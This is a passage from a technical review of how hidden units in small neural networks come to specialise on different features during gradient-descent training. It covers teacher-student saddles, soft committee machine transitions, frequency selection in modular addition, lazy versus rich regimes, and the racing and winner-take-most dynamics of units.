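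The point where the two copies come to rest is therefore a saddle. A split along v₁ − v₂ grows at the rate μ = 2 sin(α/2)/(πr), where r is now the length of one unit. This rate is about 0.60 for teacher vectors at 90 degrees and 0.17 at 30 degrees, so the units take longer to separate when the teacher vectors are similar. Differences out of the plane of v₁ and v₂ also grow, but at half the rate. If the two units start on opposite sides of the bisector and the other parts of their weights are suitably constrained, they stay on those sides and each converges to the nearer teacher vector.

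### What the theorems assume

Li and colleagues prove that when both student vectors are nonzero, every point where the gradient of the loss is zero is either a perfect match with the teacher or a saddle, from which the loss can still fall. They also prove that gradient flow converges to a perfect match from almost every starting point, however large or small the initial weights. The exceptions have probability zero under a random start. They include any start with w₁ = w₂, because the two vectors then stay equal throughout training.

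For the student to come near the saddle, the two starting weight vectors must also be small and similar in length, and neither may point almost exactly opposite to the bisector. Under these conditions, the student comes arbitrarily close to the saddle if the starting weights are small enough.

The time that the split takes depends on further conditions. Both vectors must lean towards the bisector and lie on opposite sides of it, their initial split a must not be too small, and their typical length r must be very small when there are many inputs. A small random start meets these conditions with a fixed positive probability. The time until the units visibly leave the bisector is then

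(1/μ) ln(1/a) − ln(1/r),

up to a bounded error. For random starting weights of a given size, the waiting time grows as half the logarithm of the number of inputs d. In simulations with five runs per setting, the fitted slopes were close to one half. The time from the split to the solution hardly depended on d. A guarantee that covers random starts with high probability, from the first step to the escape, is still missing.

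The proofs also cover only two student units, two teacher units, fixed readouts and inputs without structure. Equal fixed readouts give every unit the same role at the start, whereas random readouts in an ordinary network often have opposite signs. Since aⱼ multiplies the slope for wⱼ, units whose readouts have opposite signs already move in opposite directions in response to the same error.

### More data instead of more time

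Li and colleagues study how the student changes over time when it has unlimited data. Another approach is to train the student on a fixed number of examples until it settles, then check whether it has specialised. The result can change abruptly when the training set reaches a particular size.

Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, calculated these transitions for large networks with K hidden units, N inputs and P training examples. Teacher and student have the same number of units, the teacher's vectors are perpendicular, the student's vectors keep a fixed length, and all readouts are fixed and equal. This design is called a soft committee machine. The calculation treats training as gradient descent with added noise, whose strength is 1/β. For very strong noise, offset by a very large number of examples, the result depends on

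α = βP/(KN),

the number of examples per adjustable weight, discounted for noise. (The symbol no longer stands for an angle.)

To keep the description short, they give all matched pairs the same overlap R and all unmatched pairs the same overlap S. The student is specialised if R and S differ. It settles into an arrangement that minimises

α K ε − s,

where ε is the error on new inputs and s measures how many weight settings produce the given overlaps. Many more settings have R = S than a large difference between them. With few examples, sheer number wins and the units stay alike. As α grows, the error counts for more, until specialised arrangements win despite being rarer.

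| Activation | Hidden units | Transition | Critical α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidal | 2 | Continuous | 23.7 |
| Sigmoidal | 5 | Abrupt | 46.6 |
| Sigmoidal | Very many | Abrupt | 69.1 |
| ReLU | 2 | Continuous | 6.1 |
| ReLU | 10 | Continuous | 6.2 |
| ReLU | Very many | Continuous | 2π ≈ 6.28 |

In a continuous transition, the difference between R and S starts at zero and grows as the square root of the distance from the critical value. In sigmoidal networks with three or more units, the transition is discontinuous. With five units, a specialised arrangement first appears at α ≈ 44.3, already well separated from the unspecialised one, and becomes the better of the two at 46.6. The unspecialised arrangement remains stable against small changes until about 62.8, when it is replaced by a poor arrangement with R < S that persists however much data is added. Training can therefore get stuck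 even when there are enough examples to support a specialised solution.

The critical values for ReLU and sigmoidal units don't show that ReLU needs less data, because rescaling an activation function changes α. The difference in the type of transition is more informative, but it doesn't explain the mixed tanh units in the multitask networks of Saha and colleagues. Those tanh networks performed as well as the others, whereas in this model an unspecialised student makes larger errors than a specialised one.

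Beyond the transition, ReLU students can also settle into a second arrangement, with R < S, in which student vectors point away from the teacher vectors they match. It performs almost as well as the expected arrangement, and equally well in the limit of many units, because φ(z) = φ(−z) + z. A reversed unit supplies φ(−z), and the many other units, each slightly aligned with the teacher vector, together supply z. Judged by its weights, a reversed unit is as specialised as a correctly aligned one, but it responds to exactly the inputs for which its teacher unit outputs zero.

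Oostwal and colleagues simulated networks with 50 inputs and four hidden units, and found the predicted competing states with both activation functions. The simulations changed weights at random and usually kept the changes that reduced the error, so they test the theory of where training settles but not whether gradient descent would reach those states.

The strong-noise assumption is a serious limitation, since most training is not that noisy. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, removed it for networks with many hidden units but far more inputs. They define the data ratio without the noise factor, as α = P/(KN), and find a continuous transition at

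α = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

Without noise (infinite β), the critical ratio is about 0.57, or a little over one example for every two adjustable weights. With strong noise, the first term dominates, and multiplying by β gives the earlier value of 2π. Below the transition, adding examples leaves the error on new inputs at 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091. The calculation uses the replica method, a standard but generally non-rigorous technique from physics, and assumes a symmetric form of solution whose stability Afanah and Rosenow did not test.

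### Very wide networks

All these calculations assume far more inputs than hidden units. Zhou and colleagues study networks in which the number of hidden units k and the number of inputs d grow together. The student sees each example once, so the number of training steps equals the number of examples.

Such a network can learn much about the teacher before any unit specialises. It first learns the part of the teacher's function that is linear in the input, then the quadratic part. At that stage each student unit still overlaps only slightly with individual teacher units, on the order of 1/√d. Specialisation begins later and depends on the lowest-order part of the activation function beyond the quadratic. That part has order p = 3 for tanh and p = 4 for ReLU.

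A small overlap ω then grows at a rate proportional to ω^(p − 1), or ω³ for ReLU. This is much slower than the exponential growth near the two-unit saddle, where the rate is proportional to the difference itself, so the waiting time increases as a power of the width instead of its logarithm. At a fixed learning rate (step size), Zhou and colleagues estimate that the number of steps grows as k³/log k for ReLU and as k²·⁵/√(log k) for tanh. Doubling both the width and the number of inputs would therefore multiply a ReLU network's waiting time by almost eight.

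Random starting weights again supply the initial difference. Each student unit happens to overlap more with one of the k teacher units than with the others, and the estimate follows this largest overlap as it grows. Experiments with up to 560 hidden units matched the predicted scaling. The theory is approximate because it assumes that the overlaps are jointly normally distributed until specialisation begins.

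The activation function also affects where the units end up. In the simulations, tanh students eventually aligned with teacher units in the correct direction. ReLU students often ended up with some units aligned and others reversed, and remained stuck with some error. ReLU can be written as φ(z) = (z + |z|)/2, and the |z| part is the same for a vector and its reverse. Once the units jointly match the linear part of the teacher, little remains to distinguish the two directions. Li and colleagues proved that two-unit networks don't get stuck this way, because no other units can compensate for a reversed one.

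### Does the teacher supply the specialisation?

For ReLU networks of the size that Li and colleagues study, the specialised end point is largely built into the model. The teacher is a sum of separate units, and the student has zero error only in the two settings that match its units to the teacher's. Li and colleagues explain how gradient descent reaches one of these settings, and why it first makes the units more alike. Their analysis can't show that a target without separate units would produce specialisation too.

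Still, a teacher made of separate units is not enough. Suppose the activation function is φ(z) = z² and the teacher computes x₁² + x₂², with one unit for each input. Then

x₁² + x₂² = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²,

so a student whose two units each blend both inputs also has zero error. Any rotation of the units works equally well. Zhou and colleagues observed the same freedom in wide networks whose activation function had only a linear and a quadratic part. Their equations for unspecialised students described training all the way down to zero loss. Whether a student recovers the teacher's units therefore depends on the activation function as well as on the teacher.

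Another doubt is that the random inputs look nothing like photographs or text. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020) generated inputs that lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, as natural images roughly do. They found that units specialised again, which resolves the doubt about inputs. The objection about the teacher remains, because a teacher network still produced the labels from each input's position on the surface.

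The symmetry argument holds without a teacher network. Identical units receive identical updates whatever the data, and the curvature of the loss determines whether a small difference between them grows. But without a teacher made of separate units, this growth guarantees only that the units become different. Each could still respond to a different mix of features.

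## Why does a unit settle on one feature instead of a blend?

A unit starts as a blend because its random initial weights give it a little weight on every feature. It settles on a single feature only if its weight on that feature grows by a larger factor than its weights on the others. Researchers have studied this closely in *modular addition*, a task in which each feature is a wave of one frequency.

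### Modular addition and its frequencies

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to compute (x + y) mod p, the remainder after dividing x + y by p. With p = 23, for example, 15 and 12 give 4. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight θ(j) for every number j from 0 to p − 1, so its weighted sum for inputs x and y is θ(x) + θ(y). It also has an output weight ξ(j) for every possible answer j, and it adds ξ(j) · φ(θ(x) + θ(y)) to that answer's score, where φ is the activation function. The network chooses the answer with the highest total score.

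Imagine the 23 incoming weights spaced evenly round a circle. A wave of frequency k rises and falls k times on the way round:

cos(ωj + phase), with ω = 2πk/p.

The phase shifts the wave along the circle. Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 such waves, with frequencies 1 to 11, each with its own size and phase. A random list of weights normally contains all 11.

Waves suit this task because they wrap round just as the numbers do. Suppose a unit's incoming weights form a wave of size α and phase g, its output weights form a wave of the same frequency with size β and phase h, and its activation function is φ(z) = z². The unit's contribution to the score of answer j then includes the term

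α²β · cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y − j) + D), where D = 2g − h.

D is the *phase mismatch* between the two layers. If D is 0, the last factor peaks at the correct answer. If D is 180 degrees, the factor is lowest there, so the unit's signal counts against the correct answer.

The unit's contribution also contains two terms that depend on its phase. These cancel when many units share a frequency and have evenly spread phases. The factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2) is harder to remove. It weakens the signal for some pairs of numbers, and which pairs are affected depends on the frequency. He et al. measured the effect in hand-built networks of 128 units. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and practically zero with all 11. Even with all 11, the scores had false peaks at 2x and 2y, half as high as the peak at the correct answer.

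### What the trained units look like

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained a network of 512 ReLU units on all 529 pairs of numbers for p = 23. After training, each unit's incoming and output weights closely followed waves of one frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies. The output phase was twice the incoming phase, so D was almost exactly 0. The units were all similar in size, and within each frequency their phases were spread evenly.

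The units are specialised in their weights, but they aren't monosemantic, because a wave has high and low values all round the circle and a ReLU unit of this kind is active on roughly half of all pairs.

He and colleagues then replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z|, z² or z⁴, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with z or z³. ReLU is the sum of z/2 and |z|/2. The linear part cancels across units with evenly spread phases, so the network relies on the symmetric part. For this reason, they use z², which is also symmetric, in their theory. This makes the mathematics much easier, but results for z² may not hold for ReLU.

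### How one frequency outgrows the rest

The theory assumes that the starting weights are very small. The network then gives every answer a probability of about 1/p, and units barely affect one another, as in the teacher-student models with small starting weights. Frequencies within a unit don't affect one another either, because waves of different frequencies are perpendicular when one sums over all pairs of numbers. Each frequency in each unit then follows its own three equations under gradient flow:

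dα/dt = 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D.

The first two equations come from the signal term. This term is proportional to α²β, so its slope is 2αβ with respect to α and α² with respect to β. Both slopes are multiplied by cos D, the value of the last factor at the correct answer. Under the third equation, the mismatch shrinks towards zero, and it shrinks faster when the weights are larger.

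Two combinations, α² − 2β² and α²β sin D, stay constant throughout training. If α and β both start at size s, then by the time β has doubled, α² has risen to 7s² and α²β to 14s³. Since α²β sin D is constant, sin D has fallen to a fourteenth of its starting value, so the phases align while the weights are still small.

If a frequency's mismatch D starts above 90 degrees, the frequency shrinks at first, because cos D is negative. It grows only once D falls below 90 degrees, and it then passes back through the same sizes in reverse order. For example, a frequency that starts with a mismatch of 120 degrees returns to its starting size when the mismatch reaches 60 degrees. Meanwhile, a frequency that started at the same size but with a mismatch of 60 degrees has been growing the whole time.

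Once the phases have aligned, α is close to √2 · β and the second equation becomes dβ/dt ≈ 2pβ². To see what the square does, take the simpler rule da/dt = a², whose solution is a(t) = a(0) / (1 − a(0)t), with starting values 1.0 and 0.8:

| Time | Starting at 1.0 | Starting at 0.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

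Under exponential growth, da/dt = a, both values grow by the same percentage per unit of time, so their ratio stays at 1.25. Under da/dt = a², the percentage rate is proportional to a, so the larger value grows by a higher percentage and the ratio increases. (The larger value becomes infinite at t = 1. In a network, growth slows because the error shrinks.) Exponential growth can also favour one feature if that feature has a higher growth rate. But in modular addition with a separate input for each number, all frequencies are equally useful, and exponential growth at equal rates would preserve the random blend.

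He et al. call this process a lottery ticket mechanism, because each frequency's random starting size and mismatch determine its chances. They prove that when all frequencies in a unit start with the same size and only their phases are random, the frequency with the smallest mismatch stays the largest throughout, and with high probability for large p it comes to exceed all the others by any chosen factor. For unequal starting sizes, they rely on simulations, in which a larger starting size and a smaller mismatch both led to a larger final size.

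The proof uses idealised equations that are exact only in the limit of vanishing starting weights. With 11 random mismatches between 0 and 180 degrees, the smallest two are 15 and 30 degrees on average. If two frequencies start at equal size with these mismatches, the equations separate them slowly. The leading frequency has to grow to more than 50 times its starting size before it is twice as large as the other, and to nearly 500 times before it is ten times as large. If the weights become large enough to affect the output before then, the equations stop applying while the unit is still a blend. Ordinary random starts also give the frequencies unequal sizes, which can speed up the separation considerably.

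Training on only some of the pairs makes the result less clean. He and colleagues trained a network on three-quarters of them with strong weight decay. It first memorised the training pairs, and at the end of that stage (step 2,200) each unit had a leading frequency with noise in the others. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose only later, an effect called *grokking*. The researchers attribute the late improvement largely to weight decay, which removed the leftover frequencies.

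### What is known about ReLU units

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give a more general growth rule for small units, which shows why the z² theory doesn't carry over directly. They measure a unit's *utility*, the correlation between its output and the network's remaining error. If the utility depends on the unit's weights to the power q, the overall size of those weights, r, grows as

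dr/dt = q · r^(q − 1) · (utility of a unit of size 1 with the same direction),

up to a constant that sets the speed. A unit with φ(z) = z² has q = 3, because its output contains two factors from the incoming weights and one from the output weights. Its growth is therefore faster than exponential. A ReLU unit has q = 2, so its overall size grows only exponentially while its direction stays fixed. If a ReLU unit comes to favour one frequency, this must happen because its weights turn towards a direction with higher utility.

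Kunin and colleagues analysed z² units on a version of modular addition where each number is represented by a chosen pattern, shifted round the circle. They calculated that if one frequency in the pattern is the strongest, the unit with the highest utility has waves of that frequency alone in all its weights. They tested this with p = 20 and a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last, and its 18 units divided into groups by frequency. When each number has its own separate input, all frequencies are equally strong, so the starting weights determine which one a unit learns.

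Neither paper has a comparable result for ReLU units that start as random blends. He and colleagues prove a more limited result for units that already have a single frequency and aligned phases. For these units, the gradient strengthens that frequency without shifting its phase. It also adds small amounts of other frequencies, mainly low multiples of the original, which shrink roughly with the square of the multiple. In an experiment with units that started with one frequency each, a unit with frequency 1 had small amounts of frequencies 3 and 5 in its incoming weights after 30,000 steps, and of 2 and 3 in its output weights. A ReLU unit that starts with a single frequency therefore stays close to it during training. The evidence that random ReLU units reach this state is observational, although He and colleagues report that it holds for other values of p as long as there are enough units.

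He et al. found that z² units often trained unstably, because a few units with well-aligned starting phases grew so fast that they dominated the output and the rest hardly developed. The growth that makes a unit settle on one frequency can therefore also leave the network relying on only a few units.

### When early training selects and when it averages

In modular addition, each unit tends to settle on one feature, but the two ReLU units described in the last section first collapsed onto the average of two features. Both outcomes follow from how the correlation between a unit's output and the target depends on the unit's weights.

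Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2024), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, study a target that is a sum of similar functions, one for each feature. Inputs come from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, the unit's weight vector w keeps length 1, and training maximises only the correlation with the target, so units don't interact. If uⱼ is the overlap of w with feature j, the correlation is

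c₁ Σⱼ uⱼ + c₂ Σⱼ uⱼ² + c₃ Σⱼ uⱼ³ + …

The first sum comes from the linear parts of the two functions involved (the unit's activation function and the target's), the next from their quadratic parts, and so on. An order contributes only if both functions contain it. For two perpendicular features, we can compare a unit that lies along one of them with a unit that lies halfway between:

| Order | Along one feature | Halfway between |
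|---|---|---|
| Linear (1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Quadratic (2) | 1 | 1 |
| Cubic (3) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Fourth (4) | 1 | 0.50 |

The linear part pushes the unit towards an average of the features, the quadratic part favours neither an average nor a single feature, and higher parts push the unit towards a single feature. Şimşek and colleagues prove that when there is no linear part but at least one part above the quadratic, the unit converges to the feature nearest to its starting direction. Their proof assumes perpendicular features and non-negative coefficients, as well as positive starting overlaps unless the functions are symmetric. In their simulations with 1,000 inputs and two features, the unit converged to the nearest feature when the target was purely cubic or fourth-order, and to a blend when it was purely quadratic.

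Higher orders take longer to have an effect because the starting overlaps are small, as in the wide networks that Zhou and colleagues studied. With d inputs, the time a unit needs to find the features at all grows as log d if the lowest order is quadratic, as √d if it is cubic, and as d if it is fourth-order.

Şimşek and colleagues don't work out where a unit ends up if there is a linear part, but the case of two perpendicular features with only linear and cubic parts is simple enough to solve. The halfway direction is stable if c₁ is greater than 1.5 c₃. Otherwise the unit settles at an angle θ from one feature, given by sin 2θ = 2c₁/(3c₃):

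| c₁/c₃ | Angle from the favoured feature | Overlap with each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 5.8° | 0.99 and 0.10 |
| 1 | 20.9° | 0.93 and 0.36 |
| 1.5 or more | 45° | 0.71 and 0.71 |

Specialisation is therefore a matter of degree. A weak linear part leaves a unit mostly specialised, with a little of the other feature mixed in, and a strong one removes the preference for one feature altogether.

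The two ReLU units first collapsed to an average because the pull towards the average is far stronger than the pull towards either feature. When both the unit and the target use ReLU, the linear coefficient is 0.25, the quadratic one is about 0.080, the cubic one is zero and the fourth-order one is only about 0.0066. The pull towards the average weakens once the network has learned the linear part of the target.

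In modular addition, the linear part is missing because neither x nor y alone carries any information about the answer. For any fixed x, each possible answer occurs exactly once as y runs through its possible values, and the same holds with x and y swapped. Any useful signal therefore has to combine the two.

He and colleagues found that units with φ(z) = z² settle on a single frequency in modular addition, although the table shows that a quadratic part favours neither features nor blends. The output weights explain the difference. In the model of Şimşek and colleagues, the readout is fixed and the same for all features. In modular addition, each frequency has its own wave in the output weights, and training changes that wave as well. The correlation for each frequency is proportional to α²β, which is cubic when both layers are counted, and a cubic correlation favours concentration on one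 frequency.

A unit is more likely to settle on an average of the features when they overlap. If there are k features and each pair has the same overlap, Şimşek and colleagues show that for a purely cubic target the average becomes a stable resting point once this overlap exceeds 1/(k + 1). With two features, this happens when the angle between them is less than about 70 degrees. With ten, it happens unless the features are within about 5 degrees of perpendicular. In simulations with two features, the unit went to the average instead of the nearest feature once the overlap was slightly above the threshold.

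### Why the size of the starting weights matters

All of these mechanisms require the weights to change a great deal, but a network that starts with large weights can fit its training data while barely changing them.

The simplest possible network outputs the product of a readout weight a and an incoming weight w. If both weights start at 0.1, raising the output by 1 requires them to grow to about 1.005, ten times their starting value. If both start at 10, they only have to grow to about 10.05, an increase of 0.5%. If 100 pairs starting at 10 share the increase in output equally, each weight grows by about 0.005%.

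Researchers call this second kind of training *lazy*. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) credits the idea to a 2019 paper by Chizat and colleagues and describes lazy networks as staying close to their linearised form. The linearised form replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σᵢ (change in weight i) × (starting slope of f with respect to weight i).

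The slopes depend on x, so they act as a fixed set of random features. Training only changes how much each one contributes. With enough weights, some combination of the slopes can fit all the training examples, even though no unit has turned towards any feature. In the opposite case, called *rich* training or feature learning, the slopes also change.

Width has a similar effect to scale because more units share each change in the output. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, a 2019 paper, varied both. Its experiments tracked the *tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel stays fixed in lazy training and changes when the network learns features. The type of training depended on the initial scale of the output multiplied by the square root of the width. In one test case, the error on new data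 fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of training examples with feature learning, but only as the inverse cube root with lazy training. Ten times as much data would thus reduce the error to about 32% of its previous value with feature learning and 46% with lazy training.

Whether training is rich or lazy also depends on the relative size of the layers' initial weights. The experiments in *Get rich quick* (2024) confirmed that a small overall scale led to rich training and a large one to lazy training, but changing the layers' relative size could move a network from one to the other even when the overall scale was small. The slope for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its readout, so if the readouts start much larger than the incoming weights, those weights change quickly and the unit can turn. If the readouts start much smaller, training mostly adjusts them and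 leaves the units' directions as they were.

Standard ways of setting the starting weights can put a network in either the rich or the lazy regime. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) finds that Xavier initialisation is roughly equivalent to its rich setting and Kaiming initialisation to its lazy one.

For modular addition, lazy training should leave units as blends, because a frequency that has to grow fiftyfold to clearly exceed the next strongest can't do so in a network whose weights change by half a percent. But the experiments on scale tracked feature learning across the whole network, and they don't show how the share of single-frequency units falls as the starting weights grow. He and colleagues used the default starting weights of PyTorch, a standard software library, and normalised them to keep training stable. Their ReLU units specialised, but this doesn't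 show how much larger the starting weights could have been before specialisation failed.

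## Why do different units settle on different features?

In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden units aren't directly connected to one another. They interact only through the network's output, because the gradient for each unit depends on the error left after all of them have contributed. Once some units have fitted a feature, little of the remaining error concerns that feature, so gradient descent changes the other units mainly in response to what the network hasn't learned yet.

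### How a shared error redirects units

Gradient descent changes each unit so that its output correlates more strongly with the remaining error, or *residual*, r(x) = y − f(x). Suppose the correct answer is 3A(x) + 2B(x), where A and B are uncorrelated features, each with an average square of 1, and that every unit settles on one feature instead of a blend. At first, a unit that follows A has a correlation of 3 with the residual and a unit that follows B has a correlation of 2, so the pull towards A is stronger. When other units together supply 2.9A, the residual is 0.1A + 2B. The correlations are then 0.1 and 2, so the pull towards B is twenty times as strong as the pull towards A.

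This leads units to settle on different features only if some units grow before others. If all the units fitted A together, they would all be large by the time the pull towards B dominated, and turning any of them towards B would bring back some of the error on A. A unit that is still small can turn towards B without disturbing what the network has learned. We therefore also have to explain why some units grow large while others stay small.

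### Each unit learns from the inputs that activate it

Inputs that leave a ReLU unit inactive have no effect on its weights. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove what follows from this in about the smallest possible case. Their network computes

f(x) = φ(w₁x + b₁) − φ(w₂x + b₂)

from a single number x, and has to give a positive output at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1. If unit 1 is active at −1, it raises the output where the output should be negative. Gradient descent then lowers the unit's weighted sum at that point until the unit switches off there, after which the point no longer affects its weights. Once the loss is below 0.5, which guarantees that both outputs have the right sign, each unit eventually becomes inactive on the other's point, and it stays inactive if the steps are small enough. But the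 fixed readouts of +1 and −1 largely decide in advance which point each unit will handle. The proof covers how roles sharpen, and has little to say about how units acquire them.

In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) studied larger ReLU networks in which training also sets the readouts. The networks sort inputs into two classes, and each unit has one readout weight for each class's score. Pinson identifies three processes, called mutual alignment, unlocking and racing.

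*Mutual alignment* begins with the inputs that activate a unit, its active inputs. If the unit's total response is larger for one class than for the other, its readouts turn to raise the first class's score and lower the other's. Early in training, when the network is about equally wrong on every input, the unit's incoming weights turn towards a target direction g, which is the sum of its active inputs from the favoured class minus the sum of those from the other class. Units that start out pointing in similar directions have similar active inputs and therefore similar targets, and as they turn, their active inputs become even more similar. Pinson conjectures that whole groups of units come to share one set of active inputs and one target direction, at least until the loss drops.

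Pinson equates this alignment with monosemanticity, but g can mix several features. It combines everything that distinguishes the two classes among the inputs that activate a unit, and a single class may contain quite different things.

*Unlocking* is the effect of alignment on growth. Let s be the length of a unit's incoming weight vector multiplied by the length of its readout vector, and let δ be the angle between the incoming weights and g. As long as the error is roughly constant and δ changes slowly compared with s,

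ds/dt = c · |g| · cos δ · s,

where c is the learning rate. A unit perpendicular to g turns but doesn't grow, whereas a unit close to g grows exponentially.

*Racing* follows because the units in a group share the same error. The best-aligned units grow large first and provide most of the fit to the group's inputs. This reduces the error on those inputs, which shrinks g and slows the growth of every unit in the group.

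### A race between two units

Take two units with the same target, both starting at s = 0.001, and keep their angles fixed. One has a cosine of 0.9 (about 26 degrees from the target) and the other a cosine of 0.6 (about 53 degrees). If we choose the unit of time so that c|g| = 1, their sizes are

0.001 · exp(0.9t) and 0.001 · exp(0.6t).

The better-aligned unit reaches 1 at t ≈ 7.7, having grown by a factor of 1,000. By then the other has grown by a factor of 1,000 to the power 0.6/0.9, which is 100, so its size is 0.1. The lead depends on how far the units have to grow:

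| Starting size of both units | Size of the slower unit when the faster one reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 |

Assuming fixed angles exaggerates the lead, however, because the slower unit also turns towards the target. If g and the set of active inputs stay the same and each unit's readout vector starts out as long as its incoming weight vector, the equations have an exact solution in which both units end up growing at the same rate. Each unit's size is then proportional to ((1 + cos δ)/2)², where δ is its starting angle. For cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, these factors are about 0.90 and 0.64, so the lead never exceeds a ratio of about 1.4. Pinson's exponential gap therefore depends on the assumption that angles change slowly. Growth rates differ for longer when |g| differs, as it does between groups of units that respond to different inputs. In one of Pinson's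 test cases, the data formed four clusters at different distances from zero. The units formed four groups that aligned at different speeds, and the loss fell in four separate drops.

Pinson also tested the link between angle and size on greyscale photographs from CIFAR10, training networks with 250 hidden units to separate aeroplanes and cats from cars and birds. With 200 training images and very small starting weights, a unit's angle before training predicted its final size "to a large degree", and its angle after 500 steps, before the loss had dropped, predicted it very well. These judgements come from scatter plots. With more conventional starting weights, early angles still correlated with final sizes, but the exponential pattern was less distinct, and with 2,000 images it was weaker still.

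The slower unit in the example can learn a different feature only if its target changes, which happens when the faster unit has fitted its feature and so changed the residual. Until then, both units move toward the same direction, and the difference in speed alone doesn't make them learn different features. If the slower unit caught up, it would duplicate the faster one.

### Alternating gradient flows

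Kunin and colleagues describe this sequence in a theory called *alternating gradient flows*, which applies to networks with very small starting weights. The theory divides the units into *dormant* ones, which are too small to affect the output, and *active* ones, which determine it.

While all the active units are at rest, the residual is constant. Each dormant unit turns towards a direction of higher utility (correlation with the residual) and grows at a rate that depends on its current utility. At a size of 0.01, its direction changes about a hundred times as fast as its size, so it can line up with a feature while contributing almost nothing to the output. The first unit to become active may not be the best aligned at that moment, because a unit's size depends on its starting size and the utility it has accumulated since the start.

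Once a unit becomes active, the loss drops sharply as the active units change together until they can't reduce it any further. A unit may shrink and become dormant again during this phase. The new residual then gives the dormant units a new utility function, and they continue from the sizes and directions they have already reached. The cycle repeats until the loss is at a minimum or no dormant units remain.

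Dormant units have no effect on one another. A unit influences the rest only after it has become active and changed the residual. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which builds on the theory, is therefore using the word loosely when it describes dormant units as "competing" to align with informative directions.

Modular addition shows the effect of the residual most clearly. Kunin and colleagues ran an experiment with waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Each wave's share of the loss is proportional to its squared strength, so learning the strongest wave removes 76% of the loss, the middle one 19% and the weakest 5%. The highest utility a unit can reach is proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so this maximum falls to an eighth from each wave to the next. Kunin and colleagues prove that once a group of at least six suitably arranged units has fitted a wave as well as possible,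 that wave and no other disappears from the utility of the dormant units. The next strongest wave then offers the highest utility. Because the waves are perpendicular, the groups don't interfere with one another. To simplify the calculation, the proof assumes that a whole group becomes active at once instead of one unit at a time.

Units can also spread across features without any change in the residual. In the theory of He and colleagues, where all frequencies are equally useful, different random starts are enough for units to settle on different frequencies. Alternating gradient flows matter most when features differ in strength, because otherwise all the units would tend to settle on the strongest.

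The theory is limited to networks with one hidden layer. Kunin and colleagues prove that it matches gradient flow, in the limit of vanishing starting weights, only for *diagonal linear networks*, in which each unit receives a single input of its own. For other networks they rely on simulations, which agree closely with the theory. They acknowledge that loss curves in practice often have no visible steps. One conjecture is that these smooth curves consist of many small steps.

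### When a race favours shared units

Races don't always lead to more specialisation. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses gated deep linear networks, in which each input switches on a given set of pathways and everything else is linear. This makes the course of training simple enough to calculate.

The gated network model can closely approximate a real ReLU network. On the XOR task, where the answer depends on whether two inputs differ, ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and very small starting weights formed four types of unit. The networks' loss closely followed the curve calculated for a gated network with four pathways, each active on one of the four examples.

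For a larger problem, Saxe and colleagues used 10 input sources and 10 output destinations, which gives 100 possible routes. A network can reach zero training error with a separate hidden pathway for each route or with one pathway shared by all of them. But the shared pathway learns from all 100 routes, so with equal weights its hidden layer learns 100 times as fast as a dedicated pathway's, and its input and output layers learn 10 times as fast. If both kinds of pathway are in the same network, the shared one fits the data before the dedicated ones have grown much.

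The advantage of shared pathways depends on how many routes the training data include. Shared pathways dominated reliably once training covered about 40% of the routes, and the networks could then handle routes they had never encountered. This required small starting weights. Networks with large starting weights still fitted the training data, but they kept separate random representations for each source and failed on new routes.

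A shared pathway is still specialised in one sense, since it carries out one computation for many tasks. The multitask networks of Driscoll and colleagues, though far more complicated than gated deep linear networks, had clusters of this kind. The main gap in the theory is that it takes the gates as given, so it can't explain how units come to respond to particular inputs.

### Winner-take-most

Competition can lead units to settle on different features even when the labels don't require it. In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, presented in April 2026, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer trained networks of 1,000 ReLU units on 30 patterns divided between two classes. Each pattern switched on 5 of 500 input entries, and they added random noise to every example. The labels identified only the class.

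For the units with the largest readouts, the researchers tracked the average weighted sum that each pattern produced. When a unit had a positive effect on one class's score, the sums that were already larger for patterns in that class grew, while the sums for the class's other patterns fell, although the unit might be expected to respond more strongly to all of them. Some units ended up distinguishing patterns within a class more sharply than they distinguished the classes. Which patterns a unit responded to most strongly depended on its random starting weights.

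Peiffer and colleagues changed the set-up to find out what this *winner-take-most* behaviour requires. It disappeared when the network had only one hidden unit, when the units had no nonlinear activation function, or when the training data contained too little noise. In each case the units separated the two classes without distinguishing the patterns within each class, and accuracy was only about 80%.

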